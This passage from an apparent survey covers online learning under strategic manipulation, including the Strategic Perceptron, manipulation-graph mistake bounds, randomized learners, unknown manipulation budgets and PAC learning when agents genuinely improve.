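Even a rule that makes no mistakes can be hard on the people it classifies. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, Milli and colleagues objected in 2019 that pursuing accuracy raises the bar for people who are already qualified and leaves them with the burden of proving that they are qualified, known as social burden.

In The Strategic Perceptron, once the rule is correct, every unqualified agent is too far from the threshold to try to reach it, so only qualified agents still manipulate. Suppose α = 0.5, so that moving costs 2 per unit. A qualified agent whose true features are 0.1 past the line w·x = 0 has to move another 0.4 to reach the threshold at 0.5. This costs 0.8, while acceptance is worth only 1.

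Shen and colleagues try to reduce the number of agents who have to do this. In one of their examples, the qualified agents are at (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the unqualified ones are at (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and α is again 0.5. The weights (0, 1) and (1, 2) both classify everyone correctly with the raised threshold. Under (0, 1), every qualified agent is 1 unit past the line and can report its true features. Under (1, 2), the agent at (−1, 1) is about 0.45 past the line, which is less than α, so it has to manipulate to be accepted.

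The Strategic Perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake, so its updates do not favor (0, 1). It can settle on a rule like (1, 2), under which the same qualified agent must manipulate on every visit, and Shen and colleagues show that the number of manipulations can be infinite. Their widest-margin algorithm also learns from correct decisions. They prove that agents manipulate only finitely many times if the margin is larger than the budget. If agents also arrive as independent draws from a fixed distribution, the rule converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the true features. In their tests on synthetic data and data from a lending platform, this algorithm generally led to fewer mistakes and manipulations than the Strategic Perceptron.

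Requiring the margin to exceed the budget is a strong condition. When it holds, no unqualified agent can move far enough to cross the ideal boundary, so even the classical Perceptron would eventually stop making mistakes. Shen and colleagues show that if the budget is larger than the margin, every linear rule either misjudges someone or gives someone a reason to manipulate. An accurate rule then has to make some qualified agents manipulate to be accepted.

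## General classifiers, unequal agents and real improvement

The Strategic Perceptron can correct reports because agents move in a straight line towards a flat boundary. Many decisions do not work this way. A lender may use a decision tree, and an applicant may be able to open a credit card but not change jobs. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang therefore use a manipulation graph instead, which Zhang and Conitzer introduced in 2021 for learning from a fixed sample. Each node is a possible feature vector, and an edge joins two nodes if an agent at one can report the other. Moving along an edge lowers an agent's utility by 1 and acceptance raises it by 1, so agents move along at most one edge, and only if this gets them accepted. The graph's maximum degree, Δ, is the largest number of edges at any node.

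The learner has a finite set H of candidate classifiers, each of which may accept any collection of nodes. In the simplest case, the sequence of agents is realizable, meaning that some candidate makes no mistakes once agents have responded to it. The learner knows the graph but not which candidate makes no mistakes, and it sees only the node each agent reports.

### Why majority voting fails

Without manipulation, the standard method is the Halving algorithm, in which the learner follows the majority vote of the remaining candidate classifiers. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the candidates. With 1,024 candidates, it makes at most 10 mistakes.

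Halving can make a mistake in every round when agents manipulate their features. One example is a star-shaped graph, in which a centre has edges to ten leaves, with ten candidates that each accept a different leaf and nothing else. A qualified agent whose true features are at the centre arrives in every round. Every candidate would classify this agent correctly, because the agent would move to the leaf that the candidate accepts. But each leaf gets only one vote out of ten and the centre gets none, so the majority rule rejects every position, and the learner wrongly rejects the agent wherever it moves. Since no candidate was wrong, the learner discards none of them and makes the same mistake in the next round.

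The learner could instead count how each candidate would classify the agent after the agent had responded. All ten would accept an agent from the centre, so the learner accepts the centre and rejects the leaves. Unqualified agents from the leaves then move to the centre and pass. Each of these mistakes rules out the candidate that accepts the agent's original leaf, but the learner sees only a report from the centre and can't tell which leaf that was. A stricter rule wouldn't help, because any rule that lets in the agent from the centre must accept the centre or a leaf, and so also lets in agents from at least one leaf.

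### The biased vote

On the star, the only useful evidence against a candidate is an unqualified agent whom the learner accepts at that candidate's leaf. To get it, the learner must accept leaves that most candidates reject, so Ahmadi, Blum and Yang replace the majority vote with a lower threshold. Their learner accepts a node if at least a fraction 1/(Δ+2) of the remaining candidates accept it. Each mistake then removes at least that fraction of the candidates.

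- **The learner accepts an unqualified agent.** It discards every candidate that accepts the reported node, which is at least a share 1/(Δ+2). The perfect candidate is not among them, because the agent was able to report this node and would have passed.
- **The learner rejects a qualified agent.** The agent did not move, so its report is true, and the learner's rule rejects its node and all the neighbours. These are at most Δ+1 nodes, each with less than a share 1/(Δ+2) of the votes. More than a share 1/(Δ+2) of the candidates must therefore reject all of them, and the learner discards these. The perfect candidate accepts at least one of the nodes, so it stays.

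After M mistakes, at most |H|(1 − 1/(Δ+2))^M candidates remain. This number can't fall below 1, so M is at most (Δ+2) ln|H|. For Δ = |H| = 10, the limit is 27 mistakes, compared with 3 for Halving without manipulation.

On the star, the biased vote makes at most 9 mistakes, fewer than its general limit. Each leaf has a tenth of the votes, more than the required twelfth, so the learner accepts all ten leaves. Every mistake then discards one wrong candidate.

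No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than Δ−1 mistakes. If the learner's rule accepts the centre, an adversary sends an unqualified agent from a leaf. If the rule accepts a leaf but not the centre, the adversary sends an unqualified agent from that leaf. If it rejects everything, the adversary sends a qualified agent from the centre. The learner is wrong each time, but at most one candidate is, so the adversary can force Δ−1 mistakes while at least one candidate has made none.

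When no candidate is perfect, the learner reduces the weight of candidates that were wrong instead of discarding them. It then makes at most e(Δ+2)(ln|H| + OPT) mistakes, where OPT is the number the best candidate would have made. Deterministic learners can't avoid the factor Δ. For example, on the star with ten leaves, the adversary can make such a learner wrong in every round while the best candidate is wrong in at most a tenth of them. A slightly modified version of the method has the same guarantee even if the learner's graph contains edges that agents can't use, with Δ taken from the learner's graph.

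### Hidden and disclosed randomness

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang found that keeping a learner's random choice of rule secret does harm when agents are strategic. In ordinary online learning, the learner chooses at random and hides the choice because an adversary can easily exploit a deterministic learner if it knows exactly which rule comes next.

Suppose the learner on the star picks one of the ten candidates at random in each round. If agents know only the probabilities, an agent at the centre has a 10% chance of being accepted at any leaf. Even if moving is free, the learner wrongly rejects this qualified agent nine times out of ten. If the agent sees the chosen classifier before it moves, it goes to the right leaf and is always accepted. An unqualified agent from a leaf is accepted only when the learner picks that leaf, one time in ten.

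Changing the probabilities doesn't help a learner who hides the random draw. If some node has at least a 50% chance of acceptance, the adversary sends an unqualified agent who can reach it. If no node does, the adversary sends a qualified agent from the centre. Either way, the learner errs with probability at least one half, while at most one candidate classifier is wrong in each round. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach Δ/2 times OPT when moving to a neighbour is free, and Δ/4 times OPT when edges have costs.

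If the learner discloses which classifier it drew, its regret no longer depends on Δ. Over T rounds, regret grows as T^(2/3) when the sequence of agents is fixed in advance, and roughly as T^(3/4) when the adversary adapts to earlier rounds. The method again relies on accepting everyone in a few random rounds, which lets the learner see how every candidate classifier would have done.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang explain this by separating the adversary from the agents. The adversary chooses who arrives and wants the learner to fail, but the agents only want to be accepted and respond predictably. A qualified agent wants the same outcome as the learner. Telling agents the rule gives the learner more control over their responses, while the adversary still has to choose the agent before the learner draws the rule at random. But a bank would have to draw a rule at random for each applicant, so two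 identical applicants could face different rules on the same day.

### Tighter bounds

*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) nearly closed the gap between the limits of (Δ+2) ln|H| and Δ−1. It replaced ln|H| with the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can't avoid when nobody manipulates. This dimension can be finite even for an infinite set of classifiers. If it is d, the paper's algorithm makes at most on the order of dΔ log Δ mistakes, and for some graphs every deterministic learner can be forced to make d(Δ−1). The algorithm runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. When it wrongly rejects a qualified agent, there is no way to tell which neighbouring node it should have accepted, so it splits each copy that was wrong into one for each possible node.

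Much of the difficulty arises because the learner sees the true features only after it chooses its rule. Cohen and colleagues show that if the learner sees them beforehand, the best possible bound is of order d log Δ.

These limits describe the worst graph with a given Δ and can be far too high for a particular one. In an infinite graph where every node has an edge to every other, Δ and the limits are infinite, but a learner need make at most one mistake. Any classifier that accepts even one node lets every agent in, so a candidate classifier can be perfect only if all agents have the same label, and the first mistake reveals that label. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) defines a measure that equals 1 in this example. For every graph and set of classifiers, it gives the exact number of mistakes that a deterministic learner cannot avoid. The measure is the greatest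 depth of a tree of mistakes that an adversary can plan. At each step, the tree has a branch for every mistake the learner might observe, and each complete path must be consistent with some candidate.

In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) reduced regret for randomized learners to the order of √(T log|H|), the same as in ordinary online learning. With ten candidate rules in H and a million rounds, this lowers the bound on excess mistakes against an adaptive adversary from about 63,000 to about 1,500, ignoring constants. The earlier method learned only from rounds in which it accepted everyone. The new method also learns from rounds in which it rejects an agent, since rejected agents have not moved. The learner must be free to use rules outside H, such as accepting everyone, because learners confined to H can't always match this rate.

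Randomness helps less when one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. Hutton and colleagues prove that once the sequence length T exceeds dΔ², there are problems on which every learner, randomized or deterministic, must make on the order of dΔ mistakes. Over shorter sequences, a randomized learner can make fewer mistakes than the known deterministic ones.

### Agents with different budgets

So far all agents at the same node have had the same options. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang also consider two groups, one of which needs only half as much effort per edge and can therefore move two edges instead of one. The learner finds out an agent's group only after publishing the rule. If a share β of agents belongs to the group that can move only one edge, the multiple of OPT grows from about Δ + 2 to the smaller of Δ + 1 + 1/β and Δ² + 2. With Δ = 10 and two equal groups, it rises from 12 to 13.

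Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, go further and give each agent its own limit, r, on how far its reported features can be from its true ones. The learner never sees these limits. For example, a wealthy student may be able to retake an admissions test several times and a poorer one only once, and the college can't know either limit. Shao and colleagues again assume that H contains a perfect classifier.

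How well the learner can do depends on what information it gets and when. In the easiest case, it gets an agent's true features before choosing the rule, like a teacher who knows the students' abilities before setting a take-home exam. The learner can then use a method called Strategic Halving.

1. For each remaining candidate, it calculates how far the agent would have to move to be accepted.
2. It uses the candidate for which this distance is the median.
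3. If it wrongly rejects a qualified agent, the agent could not move that far. Every candidate that requires the same distance or more would also have rejected the agent, so the learner discards them.
4. If it wrongly accepts an unqualified agent, it discards every candidate that requires the same distance or less.

Each mistake removes at least half of the candidates, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes without ever learning anyone's budget.

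This fails if the learner sees the true features only after choosing the rule, as when a college asks for all of an applicant's test scores but counts only the best. On the star, if the learner rejects everything, the adversary can send a qualified agent from the centre who can reach the leaves. If the learner accepts the centre, the adversary can send an unqualified agent from the centre who can't move. The learner is wrong in both cases, and neither mistake rules out any candidate. It makes progress only by accepting leaves, where each mistake rules out just one candidate. It can therefore make |H|−1 mistakes, as many as if it tried the candidates one by one. With 1,024 candidates, that is 1,023 mistakes instead of 10.

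The table shows how the requirements grow with the number of candidates, ignoring smaller factors.

| What the learner sees | Mistakes, if agents arrive in the worst order | Sample size, if agents are random draws |
|---|---|---|
| True features before choosing the rule, reported features after | Logarithmic | Logarithmic |
| True and reported features, both after choosing | Linear | At most the logarithm squared |
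| Only reported features, after choosing | Linear | Unknown, but linear for methods that learn only from mistakes |
| Neither | Linear | Linear |

If the learner chooses at random, an adversary can still force |H|−1 mistakes, but needs roughly |H|² rounds to do so. When agents are drawn at random, the small sample in the second row is enough only if the final rule can lie outside H. The method of Shao and colleagues outputs a rule that accepts an agent if either of two candidate rules would.

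Strategic Halving works because distance orders the candidates. If an agent can reach one accepted point, it can also reach any closer one. When agents' options have no such order, for example when one agent can retake a test and another can change schools, the number of mistakes can be nearly linear even in the easiest case.

The star example depends on two agents at the centre who have identical true features, although only the one who can manipulate counts as qualified. This is consistent with the assumption of a perfect classifier, which has to be right only after agents have moved. It is still questionable, because it makes merit depend on the means to manipulate, and that is hard to defend if those means are money for extra tests.

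### Agents who really improve

In all these models, moving never changes what an agent deserves. In 2022 Ahmadi, Beyhaghi, Blum and Naggita studied agents who can both game and improve, and proposed classifiers that balance accepting many qualified agents against accepting few unqualified ones. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) considers agents who only improve. In the standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, a learner must, with high probability, reach a small error from a random sample. Here, the learner also publishes its classifier after training, and rejected agents move to an accepted point if they can reach one. The learner errs if its decision differs from what the agent deserves after moving.

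When people can really improve, a classifier can reach exactly zero error. Suppose that people with a skill of at least θ will do well in a job, and that anyone can raise their skill by r. If an employer sets the pass mark anywhere between θ and θ + r, everyone who passes is qualified, and everyone who was already qualified can raise their skill enough to pass. To find such a mark, the employer can use the lowest skill among the qualified people in its sample. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and r is 0.05, a sample of 59 people is enough with 95% probability. In ordinary learning, where people can't improve, no finite sample can guarantee zero error for this problem, because someone may always fall between the true threshold and the learned one.

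This definition of error is lenient towards the learner because it leaves out the effort of qualified people who have to improve further, and the loss to unqualified people who could have reached θ but not the higher mark. Attias and colleagues address the second problem in a graph model. They show that a learner with enough data can reach zero error and also give everyone who can become qualified a way to be accepted.

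The main difference from the standard PAC model is that, when agents can improve, a finite VC dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learnability. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. In the standard model, a set of classifiers is learnable exactly when this number is finite.

- **It is not necessary.** Suppose that every agent can reach every point. The learner needs to find only one qualified person and accept exactly that person's features. Everyone else then moves there and becomes qualified, however complicated the true rule is. If these moves were manipulation, all the unqualified agents would get in undeservedly.
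- **It is not sufficient.** Suppose that features are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that everyone between 1/4 and 3/4 is qualified, except at a single point b. Agents in this middle range can't move, and all others can move anywhere. The learner will almost certainly never see b in its sample. If it accepts only a small part of the middle range, it rejects many qualified agents who can't move. If it accepts a larger part, it may well include b, and everyone outside could move there and pass without being qualified. The expected error is at least 25%, although the true rule is just a pair of intervals, which is easy to learn in the standard model.

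The second example assumes that when agents have several accepted points to choose from, they pick the one that is worst for the learner. Attias and colleagues defend this assumption as a safeguard when nobody knows how agents choose, and it would be realistic if b took the least effort to reach. If agents chose at random among many accepted points, almost none would land on b.

Improvement can also be harder to handle than manipulation, because agents may become unqualified by following a bad rule. Attias and colleagues give the example of an athlete who trains for strength and loses endurance. If a rule for choosing marathon runners mistakenly rewards strength, it can make good runners worse.

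Cautious rules avoid these problems when the set of classifiers is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two classifiers' accepted regions is also the accepted region of a classifier in the set. Thresholds and rectangular boxes have this property. The learner can then choose the smallest region that contains every qualified person in the sample. This region never includes an unqualified point, so nobody can be accepted by moving to one, and a finite VC dimension is again enough for learning.

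Caution also works for linear rules through the origin, like those of the Strategic Perceptron. If true features are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and agents can improve by an angle r, on the order of d/r examples are enough for zero error, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner finds a rule within r/2 of the true one and shifts its boundary by r/2 towards the qualified side. This shift makes up for the learner's uncertainty, while the Strategic Perceptron raises its threshold to cancel out manipulation.

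Attias and colleagues tested cautious rules on three real datasets, including one on law students and one on online learners, and on a synthetic one. They fitted a decision tree to each full dataset and treated its output as the truth. They then trained neural networks on 70% of the data and let rejected agents in the other 30% change certain features by up to a budget r. Some networks were penalized up to eight times as heavily for wrongly accepting people as for wrongly rejecting them. These networks often started with more errors, but their errors fell faster as r grew, sometimes to zero. Most of the gain came at budgets of up to 2.0. A higher penalty worked better than requiring 90% confidence for acceptance. With equal penalties, some agents moved to points that the network wrongly accepted, which largely cancelled out the gains.

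These experiments simulated improvement, using a decision tree to determine whether a changed set of features counted as qualified. The results therefore show how cautious classifiers perform if the model's assumptions about improvement hold, but not whether a real student or borrower who made the same changes would do better.
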